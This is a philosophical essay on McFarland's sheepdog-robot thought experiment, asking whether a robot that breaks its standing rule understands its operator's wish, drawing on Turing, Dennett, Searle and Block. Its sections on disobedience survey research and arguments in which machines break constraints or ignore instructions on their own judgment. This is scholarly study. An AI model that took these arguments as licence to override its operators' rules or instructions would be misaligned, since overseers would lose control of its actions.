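# Whether a robot that overrides its own rules understands what its operator wants

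## The sheepdog robot that left the lame sheep behind

The sheepdog robot is a thought experiment about when behaviour is good evidence of a mind. In *Guilty Robots, Happy Dogs* (2008), David McFarland, a scientist of animal behaviour who also worked on robots, imagined a robot that herds sheep under one overriding rule, which is to keep the flock together. One day the robot breaks the rule and leaves a lame sheep behind, as the person working with it had wanted. McFarland asked whether the robot had realised what the person wanted. The alternative is that the robot doesn't understand anyone's wishes and its automatic behaviour is just more complicated than the person had supposed.

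The robot's operator, here the shepherd, gives it orders while it works. Its designer wrote its program. A standing rule is a priority that the designer built in and that normally outranks orders, here "keep the flock together". An override is an act that goes against a standing rule or an order while the machine is working as designed, so a robot that malfunctions because of a broken sensor has not overridden anything. Stories about disobedient machines are mostly about a machine that refuses an order, but the sheepdog robot breaks its own standing rule and does what the shepherd told it to do.

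### What happens in the field

The whole passage is on OUPblog, Oxford University Press's blog. McFarland introduces the robot in a discussion of cooperation, which he treats as one of the kinds of behaviour that make people suspect a mind. Cooperation ranges from that of ants, which do not communicate directly, to that of people, who know what others have in mind. Robots already cooperate at bomb disposal, surveillance and football, some of them by sharing both knowledge and know-how, but McFarland denies that this gives them any mental abilities. The sheepdog robot is meant as a harder case. The idea was not far-fetched, since the Oxford University Computing Laboratory's *Robot Sheepdog Project*, which ran from 1996 to 1998, built a robot that herded ducks after its team decided that sheep were too big a first step.

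McFarland's robot can round up sheep without minute-to-minute guidance. The operator can order it to go faster or slower, but cannot tell it to leave a particular sheep. The robot adjusts its own pace to the state of the flock. If it moves too fast, the flock breaks up because the animals cannot all go at the same speed. If it moves too slowly, the flock loses momentum and may head off in a new direction. McFarland calls this machine the type-I robot and writes that it is an automaton that "can do no other".

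The operator, out with the robot and a few sheep, notices that one of the sheep is lame. The robot has already slowed to this animal's pace, but the sheep can still hardly keep up. The operator would rather leave it behind, and the only way to do that is to make the robot go faster. The operator knows that the program puts keeping the flock together above everything else, but tries anyway.

At the first order, the robot speeds up very slightly and then slows down. At the second order, it does nothing. So far it has behaved as a type-I robot should. Then, without a third order, it speeds up sharply, leaves the lame sheep behind and rounds up the others.

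Later the operator asks the designer why the robot broke its overriding rule. The designer apologises for forgetting to mention that this was a type-II robot, the same as type-I "but a bit more intelligent". McFarland is reasonably puzzled, since a more intelligent sheepdog robot should be better at rounding up sheep, and this one left a sheep behind. He suggests that perhaps the type-II robot realised that the operator wanted to separate the lame animal. The order to speed up, given against the normal rules, would then have amounted to a request for the robot's cooperation.

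### Two ways to read the break

McFarland lists three beliefs that an observer is tempted to attribute to the robot: that the operator wants it to speed up, that speeding up will leave the lame sheep out of the flock, and that the operator wants that result. The first is easy to explain, because an order to go faster more or less contains the wish for speed. The second takes some knowledge of how flocks move, and a robot that adjusts its pace to hold a flock together must have something of the kind built in. The third is harder to explain, because neither order mentioned a sheep.

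The robot would have to reach that belief from context. It might reason that the operator knows it will not break up the flock, but orders more speed anyway and repeats the order after seeing it fail. This makes sense if the operator wants something that the standing rule is preventing, and at this moment the rule is preventing the loss of one slow animal. A person could work this out in a second or two. McFarland doesn't explain how a robot would do it, writing only that the robot "(somehow)" realises what the operator wants.

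On the other reading, the designer has added a condition to the type-I program under which the robot overrides its standing rule, and that condition does not depend on what anyone wants. For example, the robot might override the rule after two unmet orders within a minute. Such a robot would also speed up and leave the lame sheep behind.

The details of the story do little to show which of these readings is right. The result fits the operator's wish, but the operator chose the order "faster" because a robot that carried it out would leave the slowest sheep behind. Any robot that finally obeyed would have done the same, whether or not it had registered that one of the animals was lame. Rounding up the others afterwards is what the standing rule would require with whatever flock remained. The timing is more curious, since the robot breaks the rule after a pause and not directly after an order.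 But the pause fits both a robot that needed time to work out what the operator wanted and one in which some quantity builds up with each unmet order until it passes a limit.

McFarland supports the generous reading by describing how he understands his dog, Border. She has a special yip, which she gives with a fixed stare at him when she wants water, food, a cuddle or to go out. If she is indoors and hears a commotion outside, she comes to him and asks instead of going to the door and trying to get out, and he realises from the context what she wants. He suggests that the robot realises what its operator wants in the same way.

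The comparison is of limited help because the roles are reversed. At home, Border makes the request and McFarland, a human, works out what it means, whereas in the field the operator makes the request and the robot has to interpret it. The episode at home is a good example of a person understanding a wish from a slight signal and its setting, but it leaves open whether a machine can do the same. McFarland adds that it is tempting to credit Border with some cognitive ability for the way she seeks his cooperation. That would bear on what it takes to ask for help, which is a different skill from understanding what someone else is asking for.

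He also points out that a robot has a designer who can explain why it did something, whereas nobody can ask an animal's designer, and animals, unlike children, cannot explain themselves in language. In the story the operator does ask the designer, but the answer, "a bit more intelligent", does not explain what the type-II program contains that the type-I program lacks. Asking about that difference would have told the operator more than watching the robot for longer. The puzzle depends on McFarland leaving that question out.

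### Automata, representations and goals

McFarland's book provides terms for describing what the missing answer might be. The most basic is the automaton, which adjusts all its behaviour automatically. Its design as a whole strikes a good compromise between competing demands, but nothing inside it represents what it is achieving. The pupil of the eye adjusts in this way, narrowing in bright light and widening in the dark without its owner weighing anything up. McFarland contrasts the automaton with an animal that feels pleasure and displeasure and acts to get the best balance of the two. Both may behave in the same way, but the quantity maximised is explicit in the animal and implicit in the automaton's design.

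In the strict sense used here, an explicit representation needs a physically identifiable item that carries the information, which McFarland calls the token, and an identifiable user of that information. A shopping list is explicit because the paper carries the information and the shopper uses it. A cyclist's ability to stay upright contains a great deal of information in some sense, but it isn't explicit, because the information is part of the procedure of riding and there is no separate item for anyone to consult. (Realists about belief, in McFarland's usage, insist on an identifiable item of this sort, and functionalists do not.) For the sheepdog robot, an explicit representation of the operator's wish would be something like a stored entry meaning that the operator wants the lame sheep out, which other parts of the program read when they set the robot's speed.

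The book also sorts systems into three classes by their relation to a goal. The philosopher Berel Dov Lerner describes the classes in his 2009 review for *Philosophy in Review*, and *Goal attaining systems* (2011), a short blog post by a reader of the book, gives everyday examples of them.

- A goal-achieving system changes its behaviour, for instance by stopping, once it has reached a certain state. The post gives a doorbell buzzer as an example. The buzzer responds when somebody presses the button and does nothing to bring the pressing about.
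- A goal-seeking system tends towards a goal although nothing within the system represents that goal. A marble that spins in a bowl will come to rest at the bottom, and the shape of the bowl does all the work.
- A goal-directed system contains a representation of the goal, and the representation guides what the system does. The post's examples are a thermostat and human planning. The setting on a thermostat stands for a temperature, and the device switches the heating on or off according to how the room compares with it.

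The type-I robot is an automaton, so it is in the same category as the marble, though it is far more elaborate. It keeps the flock together because its designer matched its reactions to the way sheep move. A robot that behaved identically but stored a target value for how tightly the sheep should bunch would be goal-directed.

The type-II robot could be goal-directed, rather than merely goal-seeking, without understanding its operator. Thermostats are also goal-directed, and nobody supposes that a thermostat understands the householder. The label means only that the machine contains a representation of some goal. A type-II robot might represent the spacing of the flock, its own speed and the number of orders outstanding without representing anything about what the operator is trying to bring about. The generous reading requires that the robot represented the operator's aim and that this representation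 played a part in the break.

Another of the book's terms is "motivationally autonomous." Lerner reports that McFarland uses it for a robot that can determine which of its goals to pursue in different circumstances, such as whether to keep working or recharge its batteries. Such a robot could put speed ahead of keeping the flock together, just as it puts recharging ahead of work. To an observer, that would look like a decision to break the rules, but the robot could do it without considering what the operator wants.

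McFarland does not think that representing the operator's wish would be enough to give the robot a mind, either. He says in the extract that computer scientists can easily give robots explicit representations, and that the other aspects of mentality are the problem. His rule of thumb, as Lerner quotes it, is that an animal or robot with a mind must have both intentionality (its states must be about something), including rationality, and subjectivity (it must have experiences and know that it has them). Whether the robot understood what the shepherd wanted is therefore a narrower question than whether it has a mind, and an investigator might be able to answer it without first deciding whether there is anything it is like to be a robot.

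### The book and its verdict

*Guilty Robots, Happy Dogs* asks whether people are justified in reading thoughts and feelings into animals and machines, or whether any minds they have would be alien to ours. McFarland had long been sceptical. In *Goals, No-Goals and Own Goals* (1989), a debate between three scientists and three philosophers, he questioned whether the scientific study of animal behaviour needs the concepts of goal-directed and intentional behaviour, while the philosopher Alan Montefiore held that nobody can explain the meaningful use of language without them. McFarland is more patient with such concepts in the later book. It discusses real animals, real machines such as a robot that hunts slugs for energy, and imaginary machines such as a humanoid traffic policeman, whose possible errors raise the question of whether to blame the robot or its designer.

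Reviewers liked the biology and engineering better than the philosophy. In *Do roboticists dream of intelligent sheep?*, a review for the *Times Higher Education Supplement*, Seth Bullock (2008) thought McFarland had made a "surprisingly defensible hybrid" of behaviourism and economics. This hybrid explains what an animal or robot does by what it gains and loses from doing it. Bullock found the survey of philosophical positions dutiful and rather joyless. Lerner expected philosophers to get more from the non-philosophical sections. He thought the chapter on standard theories of mind was weak and the references somewhat dated, since they thin out towards the end of the 1990s, but he still found the book worth reading.

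The extract does not settle the case of the lame sheep. It ends by noting that many kinds of animal behaviour tempt us to infer a mental ability, and that animals have no designer we could ask. McFarland's general position gives some indication of where he would stand. He holds that observations of teaching, deception and cooperation let us describe an animal as if it knew what others were thinking, but do not yet give us good reason to say that it does. By that standard, the operator may describe the type-II robot as if it had understood, but cannot justifiably say that it did after one afternoon's herding.

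He returns to rule-breaking in a late chapter, where he suggests that a designer might enable a robot to step outside its programmed ways of deciding, take the initiative and break the rules when necessary. Lerner objects briefly, in brackets, by asking how the robot would know when this is necessary. McFarland remarks in an aside that we would hope the robot had values that kept it from doing anything stupid. To know when to break the rule, the sheepdog robot would have to know that the shepherd wanted this sheep left behind, or have some cruder signal that happened to coincide with that wish, so Lerner's question is the original puzzle again.

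The epilogue takes what Bullock calls an "abrupt sociological turn". McFarland doubts that science will resolve the philosophers' disputes, since the evidence can be made to fit almost any of the rival theories, and he concludes that social convention will decide whether we credit animals or future robots with minds. This may be right about minds in general, but it is harder to believe about whether a type-II robot explicitly represented the shepherd's wish. McFarland defines an explicit representation as a physical item with a user, so the robot either had one that stood for the wish or did not, whatever people agreed to call it.

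## Philosophical arguments about rule-breaking and understanding

### What the robot broke

When the robot left the lame sheep behind, the shepherd thought it had broken its overriding rule, "keep the flock together". In one sense it can't have, because a machine that works as built does what its program makes it do. If the robot had no fault, either something in its program ranked above that rule or the rule had an exception.

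The word "rule" is ambiguous here. The mathematician Alan Turing (1950) distinguished "rules of conduct" from "laws of behaviour". Rules of conduct are precepts such as "Stop if you see red lights", which a person can be conscious of and act on. Laws of behaviour are regularities in what a body does, such as that a man will squeak if you pinch him. People often break rules of conduct, but nobody can break a law of behaviour, because an exception would only show that the supposed law was wrong. "Keep the flock together" is a rule of conduct that the designer gave the robot. The robot broke that rule while following its complete program, which, with all its priorities and exceptions, is more like a law of behaviour.

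People argued about whether a machine can go beyond its instructions before anyone had built a computer. Charles Babbage designed the Analytical Engine, a general-purpose calculating machine, but never completed it. Menabrea described the design in an 1842 memoir, *Sketch of The Analytical Engine*, which Ada Lovelace translated and annotated in 1843. The memoir opens by dividing mathematical work into a mechanical part, which follows "precise and invariable laws", and a part that needs reasoning and belongs to the understanding. In her Note G, reprinted in *Ada Lovelace* (2012), Lovelace warned against exaggerated ideas of the engine's powers. She wrote that it does not originate anything and "can do whatever we know how to order it to perform".

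Lovelace's objection, applied to the sheepdog robot, is that any understanding of the shepherd belonged to the designer, who foresaw that shepherds sometimes want to lose a sheep and provided for it. Babbage's engine could also have followed a standing rule with an exception, since Lovelace explained in another note that one could order it to switch from one process to another whenever a specified condition occurred.

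Turing agreed with the physicist Douglas Hartree that Lovelace had no evidence of machines thinking for themselves but had not shown that they never could. He also disputed the claim that a machine can never take us by surprise. He wrote that machines often surprised him, largely because he had been careless in working out what they would do. He thought philosophers and mathematicians were prone to assume, wrongly, that anyone who knows a fact immediately knows everything that follows from it. A designer can therefore write every line of a program without knowing how it will handle a lame sheep. Turing expected critics to answer that his surprise reflected no credit on the machine. They would be right in the shepherd's case, because he was surprised only because nobody had mentioned that this was a type-II robot.

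Turing's account of learning is a better answer to Lovelace. He argued that the rules describing how a machine will react to whatever happens to it stay fixed, while learning changes more limited rules that have "only an ephemeral validity". This resolves the apparent paradox of a machine whose rules change. He compared this with the Constitution of the United States, presumably because a constitution remains in force while the laws passed under it come and go.

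Turing also sketched how such a machine might work. It stores propositions of different standing, such as well-established facts, conjectures and statements given by an authority. Some are imperatives, which the machine carries out automatically once they count as well established. If the store contains "Teacher says 'Do your homework now'" and "Everything that teacher says is true", the machine can derive the imperative "Do your homework now" and start work. Turing thought the most important imperatives would regulate the order in which the machine applies its other rules, and that the machine could produce some of these itself by generalising from experience. A sheepdog robot built on this plan might learn that a shepherd who repeats an order usually has a good reason, and demote "keep the flock together" accordingly, without anyone having written that exception.

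Turing expected the teacher of a learning machine to be "very largely ignorant" of what was going on inside it, which weakens McFarland's suggestion that with a robot, unlike an animal, we can always ask the designer. Turing also suggested that intelligent behaviour departs slightly from the completely disciplined behaviour of computation, without becoming random or looping pointlessly. On that view, the designer's remark that type-II is "a bit more intelligent" makes some sense, even though the robot lost a sheep. But a badly chosen exception would also be a slight departure from discipline, so the departure alone doesn't show intelligence.

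Some philosophers would accept all of this and still side with Lovelace. *Machine Intentions* (Berkich, 2018) describes the view that a machine's agency is at most derived from its designer's, even if it sometimes surprises the designer. On this view, the relevant question is whether the robot can have intentions of its own, not whether anyone foresaw the override.

### Obeying the order

The robot's designer had given it a standing rule to keep the flock together, and the shepherd told it to go faster. It could not do both because the flock included a lame sheep. When it broke the rule, it did what the shepherd had literally said, so it may simply have obeyed without knowing why the shepherd wanted speed.

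Whether to call the override disobedience depends on whose instructions count. In *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines*, Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues (2026) prefer the narrower term "non-compliance", meaning refusal to carry out an explicit command. By their definition, the robot was non-compliant when it slowed down again after the first order and ignored the second, and it complied when it left the sheep behind. In *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience*, Mirsky (2025) defines disobedience more widely and grades it by how much autonomy a machine has. For a machine with full autonomy under constraints, disobedience means breaking those constraints. Her examples are a warehouse robot that breaks through its fence to remove explosives from a fire and a self-driving car that exceeds the speed limit because a passenger is having a medical crisis. The sheepdog robot has less autonomy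 than either, since the shepherd can influence its speed, but it also broke a constraint when it left the sheep behind.

Plain obedience differs from the built-in condition considered earlier, under which the robot might override its rule after two unmet orders. A designer could attach any response to that condition, such as sounding a horn or stopping. An obedient robot does what it was ordered to do, so it must keep a record of its orders and act on that record. Slavkovik and colleagues make a similar distinction when they say that a machine capable of deliberate refusal must be "aware" that someone is asking it to do something, instead of reacting directly to input. They put the word in quotation marks, and the ability they describe is modest, since the machine only has to examine a command before carrying it out.

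Plain obedience alone does not explain the delay, because a robot that simply ranked orders above its standing rule would have sped up at once. The obedient robot also needs a mechanism that gives an order more weight when the shepherd repeats it or when it has been outstanding for some time. Such a mechanism is easy to imagine, and it would use only the shepherd's words and the time elapsed, not the shepherd's purposes. The generous reading also needs an extra mechanism to explain the delay.

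The literal order also differs from what the shepherd wanted. A robot could obey "Go faster" by running ahead and scattering the whole flock, which the shepherd would have hated. The standing rule alone can explain why McFarland's robot did not do this. A robot with one order, one rule and a way of settling conflicts between them could have done everything in the story.

### Whether disobedience presupposes understanding

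One could argue that a robot that overrides its own rules understands what its operator wants, because only something that understands can disobey. Arnold, Briggs and Scheutz (2022), in *Only Those Who Can Obey Can Disobey*, warn against confusing true disobedience with behaviour that merely fails to conform. They want to separate figurative uses of the word "disobedience" from uses that imply a deeper kind of agency. True disobedience, in their account, is an action by an agent that presupposes some understanding of the violated instruction or command.

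There is good reason to distinguish disobedience from mere non-compliance. A lift that stops between floors has not disobeyed anyone. Slavkovik and colleagues point out that a non-compliant machine is easy to build, since a machine that never responds to its users is non-compliant. Mirsky takes up this claim and adds that a machine with no autonomy may misread an instruction and so look rebellious to an observer.

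Researchers describe very different behaviors as rebellion or disobedience. *R-HTN* (2026) presents a planning system for games and safety applications that "rebels" when its plan conflicts with a built-in directive. The system only has to be able to test whether a given state violates the directive. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) applies its title phrase, in quotation marks, to AI agents that don't comply with their instructions, such as a language model that does a simple sum itself when told to use a calculator tool. The paper suggests that the model may be implicitly treating the tool as unnecessary. Neither usage implies that the machine understood what it was violating.

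The claim by Arnold and colleagues is therefore reasonable as a definition, but it doesn't help to show that the sheepdog robot understood anything. If true disobedience requires understanding, we have to establish that the robot understood before we can say that it truly disobeyed. Someone who watches it leave the sheep, calls this disobedience and concludes that it must have understood is assuming the conclusion. Without independent evidence of understanding, the observer is justified in reporting only that the robot's behaviour did not conform to the rule.

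The argument also wouldn't show that the robot understood what the shepherd wanted. Arnold and colleagues require some understanding of the command that the agent violates. The robot violated "keep the flock together", so if it truly disobeyed, it had some understanding of that rule. But a soldier can understand an order and disobey it out of fear, without considering what anyone else wants.

Mirsky's notion of intelligent disobedience, which means departing from an instruction to serve the person who gave it or their purposes, includes understanding the operator. The third of five steps in her model is to infer the handler's plan, which she says requires a theory of mind, the ability to attribute mental states to others. The model specifies what a robot would have to contain to be intelligently disobedient, but the shepherd does not know what the type-II robot contains. Matthias Scheutz,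 who co-wrote the 2022 paper, says in The Conversation's *Why robots need to be able to say no* that robots will need representations of laws, moral norms and even etiquette to judge whether an instructed action is acceptable. He concludes that robots must be able to disobey in order to obey. The type-II robot fits that description, since it disobeyed its designer in order to obey the shepherd.

It may be best to describe a robot's disobedience separately from explaining it. *Disobedience in Normative Multi-Agent Systems* (Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues, 2026) does this in its design for managing groups of artificial agents. The agents weigh their reasons when deciding whether to obey, but the system that governs them monitors only their observable behavior and classifies disobedience from that. Someone observing a robot in the field is in the same position as the governing system, because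 they too see only what the robot does.

### Realism and functionalism

What would the robot need in order to understand the wish? McFarland's realist answer is an explicit representation of the wish, which must be identifiable, at least in principle, apart from the role that it plays in the system. A functionalist is more relaxed and will attribute a belief to a system if the design and working of the whole have the effect of that belief, even if no separate part contains it. (This is a slightly unusual use of both terms. Philosophers generally use "functionalism" for the theory that a mental state is whatever plays a certain causal role, and many functionalists think that explicit representations play it.)

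The best argument for realism is that it makes the question about the robot factual. Suppose two sheepdog robots both leave the lame sheep, but only one has a stored entry that the operator wants this animal out. The realist can identify this difference and use it to explain the override, since the entry helped cause the change of speed in one robot and did not exist in the other. McFarland builds this view into his definition of cognition, which he restricts to processes that manipulate explicit representations.

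Functionalists reply that this rules out too much. On McFarland's definition, neither hand-eye coordination nor finding one's way home without a map is clearly a cognitive process. The philosopher Daniel Dennett gave a well-known example in which a programmer remarked that a rival chess program thought it should get its queen out early. The remark was true and useful, because an opponent could rely on it. Yet nothing in the program corresponded to the sentence "I should get my queen out early", and the tendency came from many parts working together. A sheepdog robot might be sensitive to its operator's wishes in the same way. If it reliably left behind the animals its operator wanted to leave, in circumstances nobody had planned for, it would seem perverse to deny that it understood because no single item in it represented the wish.

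A realist can answer that the chess example describes a tendency, while the question about the sheepdog robot concerns one act. Knowing what a machine usually does doesn't establish whether, on this occasion, the robot sped up because the shepherd wanted the sheep left. But the functionalist has a fair point that reliability matters more than neat storage. If the robot filled in an entry labelled "operator's wish" at random, the entry would be a physical item with a user, but the robot would not understand anyone.

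McFarland's definition also leaves unclear what counts as a user of the information. He says that the user may be something, but is most likely someone. If it must be someone, the robot needs a mind before it can have any explicit representations, and an explicit representation of the shepherd's wish can't be evidence that the robot has a mind. If the user can be another part of the program, ordinary software is full of explicit representations, which fits McFarland's remark on OUPblog that robots can easily have them. The second reading is more useful for the narrow question of whether the robot took account of the wish.

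### The intentional stance

Dennett thought we can often tell what a system believes or wants without looking for a particular item inside it. He distinguished three ways of predicting what a system will do. From the physical stance, we use the laws of physics. From the design stance, we assume the system will work as it was designed to. From the intentional stance, we treat it as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predict that it will act on those beliefs and desires. Dennett held that if this last strategy reliably predicts a system's behaviour, there is no further fact about whether it "really" has beliefs. He argued that we judge one another in the same way, as when we conclude that a neighbour wants to borrow a ladder without first inspecting the neighbour's brain.

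The usual objection to the intentional stance is that it attributes beliefs too freely, since one can say that a thermostat believes the room is cold. Dennett accepted this case as the low end of a scale. The stance adds almost nothing to our predictions of a thermostat, because we can predict its behavior from its simple design, but it helps a great deal with a person or a good chess program.

The sheepdog robot is somewhere in between. The shepherd began with the design stance, expected the robot to hold the flock together, and got two predictions right and then one badly wrong. Treating the robot as an agent that wanted to please the shepherd would have predicted the outcome but not the slow start, because a willing helper that understood the first order would have gone faster. The intentional stance works better as an explanation after the event, but it offers the least support for that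 use, because some combination of belief and desire can nearly always make a single act seem rational.

Dennett also graded attributions by how many mental states they nest inside one another, and called these grades orders of intentionality. They apply to the sheepdog robot as follows.

- Zero-order: the robot has no beliefs or desires. Orders and the movements of the flock raise and lower its speed.
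- First-order: the robot believes that the lame sheep is slow, or wants to keep the flock together. It has beliefs and desires but none about anybody's mind.
- Second-order: the robot believes that I want it to leave the sheep. This is a belief about a desire.
- Third-order: the robot believes that I want it to know that the sheep is lame.

The generous reading is second-order, since it attributes to the robot a belief about what its operator wants. Dennett recommended treating high-order attributions as hypotheses and testing them against lower-order rivals, and the story allows a rival at every lower level. But the order of an attribution doesn't determine how much understanding it implies. "The robot believes that I want it to speed up" is also second-order, yet it adds little to the fact that the robot was commanded to speed up. A more modest account could replace it with "the robot has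 an outstanding command". "The robot believes that I want it to leave the sheep" has no such simple replacement, because no one commanded the robot to leave the sheep.

McFarland suggests that the order was in effect a request for cooperation. If so, it was an unusual one, because a person making a request normally wants the hearer to recognise what they want. The shepherd had no such intention and was only trying to make the robot go faster. A robot that took the order for a hint would have done the right thing because of a false belief about the shepherd.

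### Reading a goal into a program

The intentional stance can also lead an observer to attribute a goal to a program that doesn't contain it. The standard illustration is *The Blue-Minimizing Robot*, a 2011 post on the forum LessWrong by the blogger Scott Alexander, then writing as Yvain. He imagined a robot that moves forward a little, scans the scene with a camera, and fires a laser wherever the blue component of the image passes a threshold. Anyone watching would conclude that the robot exists to destroy blue objects.

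Alexander then imagined the robot in a room with a grey projector that casts a hologram of a blue object. The robot ignores the projector and fires at the hologram repeatedly, without effect. A machine trying to reduce the amount of blue in the world would destroy the projector. The robot also lets someone put a colour-inverting lens over its camera, and then starts shooting at yellow things. Giving the robot a human-level intelligence that understands holograms but cannot control the laser does not change what it does. Alexander concluded that the robot is "a behavior-executor, not a utility-maximizer". Somebody, perhaps a government department whose enemies wore blue uniforms, wanted to get rid of blue things, but the code the engineers wrote did not give the robot that goal.

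Observers can mistake a person's goal for the sheepdog robot's own in two ways. Most obviously, they may suppose that the robot overrode its rule to do what the shepherd wanted, because the shepherd wanted the sheep left behind and the robot left it behind. They may also assume that the robot's standing rule reflected a goal of its own. If the type-II robot is an automaton like the type-I, keeping the flock together was only ever its designer's goal, so the robot did not give up one goal for another when it sped up.

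A good reply to Alexander is that describing a machine's mechanism does not show that it has no goal, just as describing a thermostat's switch does not show that it isn't regulating the temperature. One can say that the robot controls the amount of blue it detects, with zero as its target, and that holograms and lenses are disturbances it can't overcome. On this account it has a goal, though a cruder one than observers supposed. The dispute is partly about the word "goal", but both sides agree that observers can't tell which goal a machine has from a few successes in ordinary surroundings. For example, a robot that reduces the blue in the world and one that reduces the blue in the picture would fire the same shots until the hologram appeared.

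In the discussion below the post, the computer scientist Wei Dai proposed a second robot that behaves exactly like the first. It models the world as a flat grid of coloured cells, counts blue cells as bad, and predicts that any blue cell it shoots will change colour. This robot does choose its actions by their expected results, but it still shoots at holograms because its model of the world is poor. So a stupid-looking failure doesn't prove that a machine lacks a goal either. A sheepdog robot that misjudged its shepherd on some other day might have been trying to understand the shepherd, but with too simple a model of shepherds.

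### The same behaviour from different causes

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block argued that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on how the system produces it. He described a machine that stores every sensible conversation that would fit into an hour of typing, all listed in advance by programmers. When a judge types something, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with everything typed so far and prints the next line. It would pass an hour-long version of Turing's test, yet Block thought it obvious that the machine has about as much intelligence as a toaster. All the intelligence in its answers belongs to the people who made the list. Two systems could therefore behave identically in every test up to an hour long, even though only one of them was thinking.

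The main reply is that nobody could build the machine, because the number of possible conversations grows exponentially with their length and the list would not fit into the universe. Herding raises the same problem. Suppose a robot's sensors distinguish 1,000 arrangements of the flock, and once a second it records the arrangement and whether the operator has given an order. It has 2,000 possible inputs each second, so after one minute there are 2,000 to the power of 60 possible histories, which is roughly a 1 followed by 198 zeros. A physically possible robot that coped with a wide range of these would need a more compact method, which might include an understanding of flocks and shepherds. Block could grant this, because his claim about what intelligence is does not depend on whether engineers can build the machine.

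The reply doesn't help the shepherd, though. The full table is impossible because it has to cover everything that might happen, but the shepherd saw only one incident, with one lame sheep on one day. A table with four entries would produce everything the robot did. Behaviour is better evidence of how a system works when it covers more varied situations.

Even a long series of observations may not reveal the program a machine is running. Turing wrote a small program for the Manchester computer, using 1,000 units of storage, that answered any sixteen-figure number with another within two seconds. He defied anyone to learn enough from the replies to predict its response to a number they had not tried. He presumably meant the program to be hard to guess, which makes it a special case, but it shows that a short program can be unpredictable to an observer who sees only its inputs and outputs.

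A third possibility is that the robot represented its operator's wish correctly but sped up for an unrelated reason. Berkich takes an example of this from the philosopher of action Donald Davidson. Smith boards a plane marked "London", intending to fly to London in England. The plane is bound for London, Ontario, but a hijacker diverts it to England without Smith noticing. Smith's beliefs and desires caused him to board, and he gets what he wanted, but only by accident.

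Davidson's account of intention, as Berkich sets it out, rules such cases out. Someone does A with the intention of doing B if they favour B, believe that they will achieve it by doing A, and act because of that attitude and belief, with the causes working in the right way. For the robot to have sped up with the intention of giving the shepherd what he or she wanted, it must have favoured doing so, represented leaving the sheep as the way to do it, and sped up because of this. If it had worked out what the shepherd wanted but then sped up because a timer ran out, the shepherd would have been as lucky as Smith. Nobody has given an agreed definition of "the right way", which is a notorious difficulty in Davidson's theory. But the requirement that the representation make a difference to the act is clear enough to use, and both the realist and the functionalist can accept it.

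### The Chinese room

John Searle's Chinese room argument, published in 1980, holds that running even the right program is not sufficient for understanding. Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese sitting in a room with a rule book in English. People pass in questions written in Chinese, and the man follows the rules to choose which characters to pass out in reply, going by their shapes alone. His replies are as good as a native speaker's. Searle argued that the man does everything a computer does when it runs a program, but still doesn't understand Chinese.

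Searle considered the objection that a robot would be different because it has cameras and motors and can move about in the world. He answered that the man in the room could be inside the robot. Some of the symbols he received would come from the camera, and some of those he passed out would drive the motors, but he would not know this. In the case of the sheepdog robot, he might receive a string of characters that means "the operator has repeated the order", look up the rule, and write down another string that means "the operator wants the lame sheep out". A later rule would tell him to respond to that string with a third, which would make the robot speed up. The robot would then contain a string that stood for the operator's wish and was used in later steps, but the man would not know that any sheep were involved.

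The most common reply is that the man is only part of the system, and that the whole system, including the rule book and the notes, understands Chinese. Searle answered that if the man memorised the book and did all the work in his head, he would contain the whole system and still not understand Chinese. His critics responded that the man might then support a second system that understood Chinese even though he did not. The two sides have repeated versions of this exchange ever since, and which side one takes depends on whether one finds it absurd to say that a set of rules in use can understand.

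Turing had noticed the attitude behind this thirty years earlier. He wrote that explaining how a machine could do something people regard as mental does not impress them much, because they think the method must be "really rather base". He compared the search for the real mind with peeling an onion. We strip off each function that we can explain mechanically, as a mere skin, and may find nothing inside at the end. He admitted that the analogy was not a convincing argument, but it is still a useful warning for anyone who examines the type-II robot. If finding the mechanism by which the robot worked out the shepherd's wish counts as proof that it did not understand, then no discovery could count in its favour.

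Searle's argument bears less on the narrow question than on the broad one. His concern was the kind of understanding that a speaker of Chinese has and the man in the room lacks. One can accept his conclusion and still ask whether the robot contained a state that reliably depended on what the shepherd wanted, and whether that state made it speed up. Both could be true in Searle's own version of the case. Even if Searle is right, a robot without such a state would be worse at herding sheep.

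### Experience and accountability

Some philosophers think a robot would have to be conscious before it could act on anything. Lynne Rudder Baker argued in 1981 that an agent must be able to form intentions, which means thinking, with approval, something like "I shall do this". That thought requires an irreducible first-person perspective. Oedipus can demand that someone find the killer of Laius without realising that he is the killer, so thinking of oneself under a description is different from thinking "I". Baker held that no amount of third-person information adds up to a first-person thought, and that machines can't be agents because they have only information to process.

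Berkich replies that Baker's account of intention is too demanding even for people. A caveman who had to think "I shall climb this tree to avoid the tiger" before climbing would lose the seconds he needed. On Davidson's account, an agent must believe of itself that one act will bring about another. Berkich argues that this requires only self-representation, which a system can have without being self-conscious. Baker later distinguished the rudimentary first-person perspective of infants and animals from the robust one of persons. A dog that digs up a bone reasons from its own point of view without any concept of itself. McFarland's dog Border could have at least this rudimentary perspective, but Baker's distinction does not by itself show that a robot has any point of view.

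Another argument for requiring experience is that wanting is partly a feeling, so something that has never wanted anything can't know what it is attributing to the shepherd. That may well be true of grief or longing, but the shepherd's wish is more practical. To understand it, the robot has to know which outcome the shepherd would accept, which one the shepherd would try to prevent, and that the shepherd gave the order because of these preferences. None of this obviously requires the robot to feel anything.

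McFarland's own standard for experience, which requires a creature to know that it is having the experience, would be very hard to apply to a robot. By that standard, a sleeper who shifts into a less painful position does not show that they felt pain, and a robot's behaviour would be at least as inconclusive. In *On the Matter of Robot Minds*, McLaughlin and Rose (2018) discuss a thesis that would make matters easier, which they call nomological behaviourism: as a matter of natural law, a robot with exactly the same behavioural dispositions as a conscious being would be conscious too. They leave open whether the laws of nature allow a sentient robot at all. Even if the thesis were true, it would not apply to the type-II robot, which can herd sheep and respond to orders about its speed but shares few of the other dispositions of a dog or a person.

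Accountability is a separate question. McLaughlin and Rose hold that a sentient robot would have moral rights, but that sentience and intelligence together would not make it a moral agent, since many animals have both and are not responsible for what they do. They think moral agency requires higher-order intentional states and the mental sophistication normally found only in human beings past a certain age. A belief about what its operator wants is a higher-order state in this sense. If the robot has such a belief, it meets one of the requirements for moral agency but could still lack most of the others.

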